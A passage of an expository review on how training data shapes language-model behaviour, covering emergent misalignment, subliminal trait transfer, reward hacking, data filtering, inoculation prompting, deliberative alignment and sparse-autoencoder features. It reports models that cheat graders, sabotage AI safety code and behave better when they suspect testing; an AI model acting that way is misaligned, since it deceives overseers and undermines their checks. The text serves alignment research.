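Three controls narrow down the cause. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned, so training on code is not enough to cause the effect. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did not show the same broad misalignment either, whereas the insecure-code models typically still refused such requests. The most informative control kept the insecure code and changed only the request, so that the user explicitly asked for vulnerable code, for example for educational purposes, and broad misalignment did not appear. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model learns from the intent that the examples imply. In the original dataset, the assistant inserts flaws without telling the user, so "write insecure code" and "be malicious" both fit every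 example. When the user asks for the flaws, the assistant looks helpful, and malice is no longer needed to explain the examples.

The training data need not contain anything that looks like bad behaviour. In another experiment, the researchers told a model to be evil and misaligned, had it continue sequences of numbers, and then deleted the instruction from the data. The sequences often included numbers such as 666 and 911. GPT-4o fine-tuned on them gave misaligned answers, most often when a question had the same format as the training data. Fine-tuning on sequences generated with no instruction, or with an instruction to be helpful, produced almost no misaligned answers. Format also affected the code models. Some that had seemed unaffected gave misaligned answers when the researchers asked them to answer in Python strings, so tests that use only ordinary chat questions can miss the problem.

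Stopping training before misalignment appeared would have sacrificed some of the intended learning. Betley and colleagues tested an open coding model from the Qwen family, with 32 billion weights, after every ten training steps. Models trained on secure and insecure code began to differ in alignment at around step 40. They had begun to differ on the coding task somewhat earlier, but performance on that task kept improving afterwards. Misalignment also appeared when the researchers started from a model fresh from pretraining, so it is not a by-product of earlier post-training. The rates in that last test call for caution because the model would only write code. The researchers had to put their questions inside a web application, where a script that pops up the words "join my cult" could count either as insecure code or as a misaligned answer.

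Other groups have reproduced emergent misalignment by training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. Misalignment rates reached up to 40%, and the effect appeared in chat models with as few as half a billion weights. Most of these datasets are at least partly synthetic. When one group used incorrect material written by people, training produced both misalignment and a good deal of incoherence, so it is less clear how often ordinary human error has the same effect.

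Harmless data can also cause broad generalisation. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned a model to use outdated names for bird species. It then behaved in unrelated conversations as if it were the nineteenth century, for instance by citing the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. They also built a dataset of 90 facts that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner. No single fact was harmful or identified him, so a reviewer who checked each example would have had no reason to reject any of them. But a model trained on all of them adopted his persona and became broadly misaligned.

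In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) studied why training favours the broad lesson over the narrow one. They fine-tuned models on a narrow set of harmful examples and added a penalty for changing the models' answers in other domains. With the penalty, a model could learn the narrow lesson, giving bad advice in the training domain and behaving normally elsewhere. But the general solution achieved a lower loss and was more robust to small disturbances to the network. The two solutions resemble the loud and faint cues in the linear classifier. The general solution also had more influence on the models' predictions on ordinary pretraining text, which suggests that pretraining had already made "malicious" an important distinction for the network.

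Emergent misalignment can also arise in reinforcement learning, with no dataset of bad answers. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied *reward hacking*, which means obtaining the reward without doing the task. For example, a program might exit early with a code that the grader counts as success. They gave a pretrained model information about such tricks, through synthetic documents or a prompt, and trained it on coding environments from Anthropic's production runs that they knew could be exploited. The model learned to cheat. It also reasoned about malicious goals, cooperated with fictional malicious users and, in 12% of attempts at one task, tried to sabotage code for AI safety research.

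Ordinary safety training on chat prompts made that model behave well in chat, but it remained misaligned when it worked as an agent with tools. The safety examples were equally consistent with "behave well" and "behave well in chat". Anthropic ran this study on its own models and environments and deliberately gave the model knowledge of the tricks, so the rates do not describe its released products. Betley and colleagues cite separate work that also found emergent misalignment after training on reward hacking.

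### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers often train models on text that other models wrote. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text can pass on a trait it never mentions. They told a teacher model to prefer owls, had it generate sequences of numbers, and kept only the correctly formatted ones. They then fine-tuned a student, a copy of the original model without the instruction, on these sequences. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning. Students did not show this increase when their teachers had no such instruction or preferred other animals. The researchers call the effect *subliminal learning*.

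Misalignment can also pass from teacher to student. Cloud and colleagues made a misaligned teacher by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on insecure code, then removed 34 numbers with bad associations from its output. A student trained on the remaining output gave misaligned answers to neutral questions about 10% of the time, roughly ten times the rate in the controls. In a more realistic version, the teacher wrote out its reasoning on school mathematics problems, and the researchers discarded wrong answers and anything that hinted at misalignment. The student's rate was still about 8%, compared with under 1% for the controls.

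The explanation fits in a few lines of algebra. Let the teacher and student start with the same weights, and let learning the trait move the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. For any input, however unrelated, let J be the matrix that converts a small change in weights into a change in output. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by JΔ. Training the student to imitate the teacher, with a squared-error loss and a small step size ε, moves the student's weights by ε JᵀJΔ. The inner product of the two movements is

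Δ · (ε JᵀJΔ) = ε |JΔ|²

This cannot be negative, so the student moves partly in the teacher's direction or, at worst, at right angles to it. Because the teacher's step reduced the loss for the trait, the student's step reduces it too.

A network with two weights shows why it matters that the teacher and student start from the same weights. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The teacher and student both start at (0, 0), and learning the trait moves the teacher to (1, 1). On the input (1, 0), the teacher outputs 1 and the student outputs 0, so imitating the teacher increases the student's first weight, just as learning the trait increased the teacher's. A student that started at (3, 0) would output 3, so imitating the teacher would reduce its first weight, the opposite of the change that learning the trait made in the teacher. Cloud and colleagues found the same dependence in practice. Traits generally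 did not pass between different base models, except between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which reportedly share a starting point.

The proof covers only one small training step, but in experiments the effect often survived full fine-tuning. It was less consistent in the open Qwen and Gemma models, where preferences for some animals did not transfer at all. Models also did not pick up the trait when they saw the numbers in a prompt without being trained on them. Inspecting training examples is therefore not always enough for a developer. It also helps to know which model generated them and, if the trait is a concern, to use a model from a different family. Several of the researchers also worked on the emergent misalignment study.

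### Filtering the training data

Filtering is the most obvious remedy. When OpenAI found the source of the goblins, it removed the reward and filtered out training examples that contained creature words. Even this simple filter needed judgement, because most mentions of frogs in the data were legitimate. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, so OpenAI added an instruction to suppress goblins in Codex, its coding tool.

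Filters on pretraining text usually aim to keep a model from learning dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats and trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the rest. Attackers often undo safety training by fine-tuning a model on harmful text. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps of such fine-tuning on 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities, but the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for instance by a search tool.

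Dropping a whole document because of one paragraph wastes the rest, so Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens in *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering*. They used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. If a travel memoir has one passage about the dose of a malaria drug, a document filter has to keep or discard the whole memoir. A token filter can keep the memoir and either exclude the medical tokens from what the network is trained to predict or replace them with a placeholder. Token filtering reduced medical ability as much as document filtering did, and it reduced other abilities less.

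The effect grew with model size. Rathi and Radford estimate that the largest filtered models would need about 7,000 times as much computation as unfiltered ones to do as well on medical text. The researchers could still train the filtered models to respond appropriately to medical questions, which matters because refusing a question depends on recognising its subject. Their method draws partly on interpretability, since they used sparse autoencoders to label tokens, then trained a classifier that needs little computation to do the same job.

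In all of these cases, the developers had to decide beforehand what to remove. Filtering also works better for subjects than for dispositions, because medical terms occur in recognisable places while flattery appears throughout letters, novels, interviews and advertisements. A filter that judges the content of each example cannot detect a problem that comes from a combination of individually harmless examples, as with the 90 biographical facts, or from patterns with no readable meaning, as with the owls.

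### Asking for the unwanted trait during training

*Inoculation prompting* changes the prompts in the training data but leaves the troublesome responses as they are. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Inoculation Prompting: Eliciting Traits from LLMs During Training Can Suppress Them at Test-Time*. The developer writes a short instruction asking for the trait that the model should not learn, adds this instruction to the prompt of each training example, and fine-tunes the model as usual. The developer then uses the model without the instruction.

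In one demonstration, every response in the training data was in Spanish and in capital letters, but the researchers wanted the model to learn only the capitals. During training, they added an instruction saying that the assistant always speaks Spanish. When they removed the instruction after training, the model answered in English, still in capitals. The instruction separated the two traits without any new responses being added to the data.

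The likely reason is that training changes a network most where its predictions are poor. Suppose a model flatters with a probability of 0.1 under an ordinary prompt and 0.95 when told to flatter, and that one of its adjustable numbers makes flattery more likely under every prompt. With the standard log loss, a flattering example pushes that number up in proportion to one minus the probability, so the push is 18 times weaker with the instruction (0.05) than without it (0.9). Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) independently studied the same idea in *Inoculation Prompting: Instructing LLMs to Misbehave at Train-Time Improves Test-Time Alignment*. As this account predicts, the instructions that drew out the unwanted behaviour most strongly before training tended to protect best against it.

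OpenAI rewarded the Nerdy style only under the Nerdy prompt, and the goblin habit still spread. This is not a clear counterexample, because the prompt asked for playful language but did not mention creatures, so the model still had to learn the goblins from training. An instruction to use goblins in every metaphor might have contained the habit, but nobody has reported trying one, and writing it would have required knowing about the goblins.

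Removing an instruction can have opposite effects, depending on when it is removed. In the experiment with evil numbers, the instruction was present when the model wrote the data but absent when the next model trained on it, so the second model acquired the trait as its own default. With inoculation, the instruction is present during training and removed only in use, and the trait stays largely tied to the instruction. The control in which users explicitly asked for insecure code works similarly. When Cloud and colleagues used a model trained on that benign version as a teacher, its numbers did not make students misaligned.

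Tan and colleagues report that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment, the effect of hidden triggers planted in the data, and the subliminal transfer of traits. MacDiarmid and colleagues tested it in reinforcement learning, a more demanding setting. They changed one line of the system prompt to present reward hacking as acceptable, and the misalignment that resulted from learning to hack fell by 75% to 90%. The model still hacked in more than 99% of cases, so a developer who wants working code still has to fix the training environments.

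How much a developer must know in advance depends on the trait. Tan and colleagues reduced emergent misalignment with a general instruction describing a malicious assistant, so they did not have to list every form the malice might take. The same instruction would not help with unrelated traits, such as talk of goblins or nineteenth-century opinions. A developer also has to avoid inoculating against useful traits. If an instruction to flatter also makes warmth unsurprising, the model may learn less of the warmth the examples were supposed to teach.

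### Explaining the intended values

Examples can also come with an explanation of the rule behind them. OpenAI's *deliberative alignment* (Guan, Joglekar et al., 2024) starts with a written safety policy. A model receives the policy and a prompt, reasons in writing about how the policy applies, and then answers. Another model grades the results, and the developers keep the good ones. They then delete the policy from the prompts and fine-tune a model on the remaining text, so the trained model has to recall the policy. Afterward, they train it with reinforcement learning, using a grader that can see the policy.

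The method addresses underspecification. A refusal to explain how to pick a lock might teach a model to avoid crime, to avoid locks or to avoid questions that begin with "how". Training on reasoning that cites the relevant rule makes the first lesson more likely. Guan and colleagues report that the approach made models harder to trick into harmful answers and also less likely to refuse harmless requests, two goals that usually conflict. It also improved behaviour in situations outside the training data. These are OpenAI's results on its own models and policies.

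A later test involved Apollo Research, an outside organisation that studies deception in AI systems. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about principles against covert action, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding information. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% across a broad set of tests unlike the training data. Serious failures remained, and the trained model more often wrote in its reasoning that it was probably being tested. The researchers found that awareness of being tested itself reduced covert behaviour, so part of the improvement may not carry over to ordinary use.

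Explanations can also be added much earlier, during pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on corpora with different amounts of writing about AI behavior. Adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI reduced the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%, while adding documents about misbehaving AI increased it. Post-training reduced these differences but didn't remove them. The documents mostly show good conduct rather than argue for it, so the study is more direct evidence that descriptions influence a model than that reasons do.

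The main advantage of this approach over filtering and inoculation is that developers can specify what they want without predicting each way training might go wrong. But a written value helps in an unexpected case only if the model applies it there, and a stronger incentive elsewhere in training can override it, as apparently happened to OpenAI's guidelines against sycophancy in the GPT-4o update.

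### Which methods won in an automated search

Researchers at Anthropic, its fellows programme and the University of California, Berkeley compared a large number of training methods in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed 1,601 methods for correcting ten known faults, including sycophancy, deception and reward hacking, in open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion weights. Each method was limited to about 30 minutes of training on one processor and could not copy answers from a stronger model. The best method for each fault reduced it on benchmarks and, with few exceptions, in simulated conversations that were not used to choose the method.

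Most of the proposals used familiar training objectives, with supervised fine-tuning as the main method in 56% and preference optimisation in 28%. Almost all built examples from templates, and 74% used responses from the model being repaired. About 55% included matched pairs, examples that differ in only one respect. The winning method for deception shows what these pairs are for. It put a false statement in some prompts and trained the model to correct it, and put a true statement in otherwise identical prompts and trained the model to accept it. Without the second set, the model could have fitted the data equally well by contradicting every statement. The second set is a machine-written version of the conflicting example from the two-cue problem. The method closed 82% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score.

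Sycophancy was harder to fix with data. Chen and colleagues repeated the search on a Qwen model with 2 billion weights and restricted what the agents could use.

| What the agents could use | Share of the gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on unaltered public data | 6.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on any data they could construct | 4.5% |
| The same, plus a term that keeps the model close to a frozen copy of itself | 18.7% |
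| Any method | 26.4% |

The added term compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next token, instead of training the model to imitate one written answer. In one common form, the frozen copy gets a question without the user's opinion and the model in training gets it with the opinion, so the model learns to answer as it would have without the opinion. The best method overall also steered the frozen copy's activations away from sycophancy to make it a better teacher, then trained the model to match it. The best result on sycophancy therefore combined constructed data, a different objective and a feature-level tool.

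That comparison covers one fault in one small model, with a single search per row, and the researchers did not repeat their held-out tests for it. The score is also a geometric mean, so it depends heavily on the hardest benchmark. Fine-tuning on constructed data closed 37% of the gap on a benchmark of feedback to users, but only 1.1% on one about judging people's conduct in personal disputes. Data could teach the model to be candid in one setting but not in general.

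After the repairs, all ten of the main winning models scored lower on following precise instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The study's check did not reject the models for these drops because its samples were too small to distinguish them from chance. A separate search tried to fix ten faults together in a model with 32 billion weights. Its highest-scoring candidate closed more than twice as much of the gap as the best acceptable one, but it refused too many harmless requests. Excessive refusal accounted for 69 of the 73 rejections in that search.

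Data alone did better on a much stronger model. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 try to improve the alignment of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 by changing only the training examples. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found roughly 2,400 examples that brought the model to 65% on their alignment measure, compared with 72% for the released version. The early version had already received some alignment training, and the measure covered only the ten faults that the search was trying to fix. The researchers also did not test whether the gains in any of their models would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Every search began with a named fault and a way to score it, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents would have nothing to optimise if nobody had yet described the fault.

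## Tests of whether extracted features match concepts

The best repair for sycophancy in Chen and colleagues' search steered a model's activations away from that concept. Such an intervention is only as precise as the match between the feature and the concept. This match is least certain for features from sparse autoencoders, which are trained without labels.

### How a sparse autoencoder takes an activation apart

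Individual numbers in an activation rarely stand for single concepts. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which the network represents more features than its activations have dimensions, so the features' directions cannot all be at right angles to each other.

For example, a plane has room for two perpendicular directions, but we can fit three features into it at 120 degrees to one another. We read a feature by taking the inner product of the activation with the feature's direction and counting negative results as zero. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the readings are 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If the second is also active, with strength 0.5, the readings are 0.75, 0 and 0, so the second feature is missed. Superposition therefore works best when few features are active at once.

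A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the separate features. Its *encoder* turns an activation x into a list z of feature strengths, and its *decoder* rebuilds the activation from the list:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Training sets the matrices W and the offsets b. The function σ replaces negative values with zero or, in some versions, any value below a learned threshold. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction. The list z is much longer than x. For Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model whose activations have 1,152 numbers, Google's public dictionaries hold between 16,384 and 262,144 features. Training minimises

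|x − x̂|² + λ · S(z)

The first term is the reconstruction loss. S(z) is the sparsity penalty, either the sum of the feature strengths (an L1 penalty) or the number of active features (L0). A *top-k* autoencoder does not need the penalty, because it keeps the k largest strengths and sets the others to zero.

Suppose x is (2.2, 1.6, 0.3) and the dictionary has five features, including "praise" with direction (1, 0, 0) and "missing cost" with direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). The inner product of x with the praise direction is 2.2, but this overstates the praise because the two directions overlap. The encoder can correct for the overlap by reading praise along (1, −0.75, 0), which gives 1, and missing cost along (0, 1.25, 0), which gives 2. Say the other three features get negative values, so their strengths are zero. The decoder then computes

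1 · (1, 0, 0) + 2 · (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (2.2, 1.6, 0)

and leaves an error of (0, 0, 0.3), whose squared length is 0.09. If each active feature costs 0.1, a third feature that removed this error would cost more than it saved.

Researchers steer with a feature by changing its strength, decoding the new list of strengths and adding the error back (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026, *Steering LLMs?*). Setting praise to zero changes the activation to (1.2, 1.6, 0.3). The error term is unchanged, so any flattery the dictionary did not capture remains.

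To name a feature, a language model usually reads passages that strongly activate it and writes a short description. Researchers can score the description by testing how well it separates passages that activate the feature from passages that do not. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, scored descriptions this way for dictionaries with about 32,000 features. The average score was 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a quarter scored below 0.62. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, found that none of the groups of features extracted from prompts about Spain had a description mentioning Spain. Some groups for the word "beautiful" included features supposedly about Scotland.

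Poor labels weaken control but don't prevent it, because a developer can check a feature against texts known to contain the concept. They are a bigger problem when a developer searches the labels for "flattery", finds nothing and concludes that the network has no such feature.

### Dictionaries that differ by random seed

If a network had one true list of features and autoencoders could find it, two autoencoders trained on the same activations should produce the same list. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched each feature in one autoencoder with a partner in the other, and counted it as shared if its encoder and decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.) For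 Pythia 160M, a small language model, 42% of the features were shared. For autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on activations from Llama 3 8B, a larger model, 30% were shared.

Training more dictionaries only slowly reduced the share of features that appeared in just one. With nine dictionaries for Pythia, that share was still about 35%. Some of these features had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in another dictionary responded to short strings of characters inside longer words. Dictionaries overlapped more when they were smaller, were trained longer, or used an L1 penalty instead of top-k. Earlier studies of GPT-2 had found more than 90% agreement using small dictionaries with an L1 penalty.

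Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, report that stable features, which recur across dictionaries, carry most of the information needed to rebuild activations and preserve the model's predictions. Unstable features have little individual effect and mostly respond to rare surface forms. Groups of unstable features tend to occupy the same region of activation space in every dictionary. Two dictionaries may therefore have features that lie in the same plane but point in different directions, as in the 45-degree rotation of flattery and warmth. A developer could use either dictionary to remove everything in that plane, but this would remove warmth along with flattery.

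A developer can still use a seed-dependent feature that has passed other tests, but a concept missing from one dictionary may still be present in the network. A developer who relied on one dictionary to monitor training for unanticipated lessons could therefore miss some. Pooling features from several dictionaries reduces this risk, and Gerasimov and colleagues built more stable autoencoders this way, but pooling would not recover a concept that every dictionary missed.

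A test of whether features match concepts can also be too easy to pass. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which the encoder or decoder kept its random starting values. When classifiers could use five features to detect a concept, the partly random versions did only 3% to 8% worse. Detecting a concept accurately from a few features is therefore weak evidence that training found the network's own concepts.

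### Features that split and features with gaps

Even a stable feature may cover the wrong range of cases. In *feature splitting*, one feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. In *feature absorption*, a general feature fails to activate in some cases where it should, because a more specific feature has taken over its role. For example, a dictionary might have one feature for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". Both should be active for "lion", but the sparsity penalty discourages activating both. If the "lion" direction already includes a little of "starts with L", the "lion" feature is enough by itself, and the "starts with L" feature stays inactive for that word.

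Chanin and colleagues measured splitting and absorption in *A is for Absorption* (2024), using Google's public dictionaries for Gemma 2. To detect splitting, they trained a classifier to recognise a word's first letter from one dictionary feature, then from two, and so on. Adding a second feature helped considerably with L, which showed that the L feature had split, but made little difference with N. Absorption was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries.

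Splitting makes more work for a developer, who has to find all the pieces, but absorption is more dangerous for control. For example, the general feature might be "praise" and the specific one "calls the user a visionary". Subtracting "praise" would remove mild compliments but might leave the most extravagant ones untouched. If a training penalty used the same feature, the model could lower the penalty by becoming more extravagant. Absorption would therefore prevent a developer from guaranteeing control with one feature, though finding and grouping the specific features could still reduce flattery.

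The theory of atomic features offers a more optimistic account of splitting. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg suggest that dictionaries go through three stages as they grow. A small dictionary merges concepts that often occur together, a medium one has a separate feature for each common combination, and a large one separates the general concept from its specific versions. They found an example in an embedding model's features for texts that begin with "a". In a dictionary of 512 features, one feature was active for 88% to 100% of the texts with each of four second letters. With 2,048 features, the best general feature was still active for every text that began with "ah", but for only 24% of those that began with "ab", which another feature now covered. At much larger sizes, a good general feature returned.

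The dip disappeared when the researchers let the smaller dictionaries use more active features per text. Splitting may therefore result mostly from requiring too much sparsity, which developers can fix. But enlarging a dictionary helps more slowly with rare concepts. The theory guarantees that a dictionary will recover a concept if it occurs often enough compared with all the concepts too rare to fit in the dictionary. If frequency fell with the square of a concept's rank, a dictionary four times as large would be guaranteed to recover only about twice as many concepts. In simulations, dictionaries recovered many more concepts than the theory guarantees.

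Peng and colleagues found that about 70% of features persist in every larger dictionary, whereas Paulo and Belrose found that 30% persist across seeds, but the two figures measure different things. The 70% figure is for fairly small dictionaries, whose features should be the common ones. Paulo and Belrose compared dictionaries of equal size, including all their rare features, and required the encoders to match as well.

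### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

A developer can use an imperfect feature if it detects or changes flattery better than the alternatives, even without the one true list of features. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on 500 concepts at each of four places in two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion weights. The concepts came from the automatic labels of Google's sparse autoencoders. For each concept, a language model wrote texts that contained it and misleading texts that used a related word in another sense.

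For detection, the score is the probability that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. For steering, a language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The answer's score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero.

| Method | Detection (0 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
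|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights (LoRA) | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

Using labelled texts to choose the autoencoder feature nearly closed the gap in detection, so the automatic labels were a large part of the problem. Wu and colleagues say that these labels tend to describe particular words and miss more abstract ideas. But better selection did not help steering. The linear probe was among the best methods for detection and among the worst for steering, so a direction that detects a concept well may work poorly for steering. The high score for counting words suggests that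 many of the detection tasks were easy.

Later studies got somewhat better results by choosing features more carefully. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) improved steering by dropping features whose effect on the model's output did not match the words associated with them. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour were often not the best ones for steering it, and suggested adding neighbouring features produced by splitting. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) optimised sparse features directly. This beat optimising the raw activation on five of six kinds of writing task, though the scores were sometimes as close as 1.399 to 1.389.

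Jørgensen and Hansen, at the Technical University of Denmark, present the most direct rebuttal. They matched autoencoder features with the tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Steering with these features and labels scored close to the LoRA result from AxBench on several of the sites, but below prompting. The method keeps only the 50 best matches per site, so it shows that some features correspond well to topics such as baseball, but not that a concept chosen by a developer has a good feature. Despite these results, Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as controlled damage to the model and doubt its usefulness in production.

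In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng et al. (2025) accept that sparse autoencoders may be worse for acting on known concepts, but argue that discovering unknown concepts is a different task. A benchmark like AxBench supplies a concept and tests whether a method can detect or produce it. An auditor who wants to know why a model treats some applicants unfairly needs the method to find the concept, which a probe cannot do.

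Given this distinction, a developer could use a sparse autoencoder to find a suspicious lesson during training, then collect labelled examples of it and act on it with a probe, a better steering direction or inoculation prompting. Poor performance on known concepts would then weaken only the case for using autoencoder features directly. This approach still depends on the autoencoder detecting the lesson, and results on known concepts cannot show how often it would. Potts (2025), who co-wrote *AxBench* and strongly supports interpretability research, observes in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that, as far as the public knows, no analysis of GPT-4o's internals gave warning of its sycophancy or helped to fix it.

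### Whether changing a feature changes behaviour as expected

A feature can also express a concept that the model does not rely on. Deng and colleagues tested reliance directly in Gemma 2 2B by grouping features that became active together across layers, then switching some groups off and strengthening others. Asked for the capital of China, the model normally answers "Beijing". When they switched off the China group and strengthened a Nigeria group, it answered "Abuja". When they replaced the group for capitals with the group for languages, it answered "Chinese".

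Swapping one country for another worked in 96% of cases, and swapping the question asked about a country worked in 93%. For translation, changing the target language worked in 98% of cases and changing the word in 75%. Changing a verb worked in only 48% of cases, and the researchers never succeeded in switching the task to giving its synonym, antonym or past tense. Groups of features captured concepts better than single features did, and switching off a group usually left the model's performance on other tasks intact.

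Success with country names may be weak evidence about flattery, because flattery is a way of answering rather than a subject. The target answer for country names was also only a word or two, which makes success easy to check, whereas a model might flatter less in many ways, including by becoming curt.

Steering some features hardly changes a model's behaviour. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) selected features that were more active on a task than on neutral text and had at least some effect on the output. It then increased the steering strength until the model's behaviour changed. In a model with 9 billion weights, 2.7% of these features at layer 20 produced no such change within the tested range, compared with 46% at layer 36.

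A feature with no causal influence on the model's behaviour is useless for steering the model during training. It may still be useful for selecting training examples, which only requires detection. Developers can test for influence by steering with the feature before training starts. This makes lack of influence one of the more manageable failures, although the test only covers the model at that point.

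### What fine-tuning does to features

Experiments can test McGrath's concern that features drift during training. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks and measured the activations with Google's dictionaries for the original model. The fine-tuned activations kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.96 with the originals, but the feature strengths changed much more. On a task about whether one sentence implies another, their similarity at layer 22 fell to 0.740 after 400 examples and 0.557 after 2,000 (the paper's introduction gives 0.509). At layer 7 it was still 0.874 at the end.

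These results are compatible, as the activation from the earlier example shows. Suppose fine-tuning moves it from (2.2, 1.6, 0.3) to (1.6, 2.0, 0.3). The two vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.96, but the encoder's reading for praise falls from 1 to 0.1 and its reading for missing cost rises from 2 to 2.5. The encoder subtracts one part of the activation from another, so a small change in the activation's direction can change the readings a lot.

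The meaning of the drop is less clear. The model may represent less praise, or it may represent the same praise in a slightly different direction that the old encoder misses. Chopra, an independent researcher, takes the drop as evidence of a real change because the dictionary stayed fixed, but a fixed dictionary may fit the model less well after the model changes. The study also does not report how far the feature strengths would move after a random disturbance of the same size, which would help distinguish the two explanations.

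Chopra also reports that fine-tuning disrupted features unrelated to the task. Among the features that changed most at layer 22, 4 of 10 were for computer code in the sentence task, as were 5 of 20 in a mathematics task. This is weak evidence of side effects, because the samples are small and a language model sorted the features by their automatic labels. By contrast, *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) found that when a Qwen model with 7 billion weights was fine-tuned on mathematical reasoning, most of the change was in a small subset of features tied to particular abilities.

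In more extreme cases, the old dictionary stops working. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) found that after ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP, a model that relates images to text, a dictionary made beforehand could no longer reconstruct the activations accurately. Penalizing the model for moving its representations away from their original values kept the dictionary usable while still letting individual features change. This penalty might also prevent the model from learning something the developer wants.

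Drift could block control in a long training run that relies on a fixed dictionary, because the intervention would gradually act on the wrong thing. In a short run, or at an early layer, drift may only weaken control. Developers can retrain the dictionary during the run, but its features depend on the random seed, so the new dictionary may have no counterpart for the old flattery feature, and someone has to find the concept again. A probe is easier to update because its labelled examples still define the concept, as long as they resemble what the model now produces.

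### Curved representations and decomposed weights

Better dictionaries may not be enough if networks represent some concepts along curves. Paulo and Belrose mention evidence for features that no single direction can capture, and suggest that autoencoders with different seeds might approximate them in different ways. Suppose a network placed the days of the week around a circle. One dictionary might use two perpendicular axes and another might use seven directions, one for each day. Both could rebuild every activation. But removing one of the two axes would move most days to points inside the circle, where the network represents no day. For a concept like this, subtracting even a carefully chosen direction is the wrong kind of intervention. A classifier may still detect the concept, since it can use several directions together. Experiments are needed to find out whether flattery is closer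 to a direction or a curve.

Another approach is to decompose the weights instead of the activations. This is attractive for controlling training because training changes the weights. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits a language model's weights into many simple components, only a small fraction of which should be needed for any given input. To check that the others are unnecessary, the method removes many of them at once, including combinations chosen by an adversary to do as much harm as possible, and requires the model's output to stay the same. This requirement is stricter than reconstructing an activation accurately because it concerns what the network computes.

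The identifiability problem also applies to weights. A simple component maps one direction in its input to one direction in its output. Suppose a layer copies two numbers unchanged, one for flattery and one for warmth. We can describe it as one component that copies flattery and another that copies warmth, or as one that copies "flattery minus warmth" and another that copies "flattery plus warmth". Both pairs add up to the same weights.

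*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) addresses this by tying each weight component to the activation features it reads or writes, so the activations help decide which of the possible decompositions to use. The paper demonstrates the method on Qwen-3-8B and reports that editing the components has predictable effects. But if the features come from an unstable or badly split dictionary, the weight components may well inherit its faults.

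## Experiments that find and correct unwanted concepts in preference data

A feature can be useful for screening training data even if it doesn't steer the model well. With preference data, a developer can look for features that separate the preferred answers from the rejected ones, decide which differences the model should learn, and correct the training signal for the rest. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla and colleagues at Goodfire tried this on a large public dataset, using corrections based on the mathematics of preference training.

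### Subtracting a concept from the reward

For a single prompt, preference training commonly maximises

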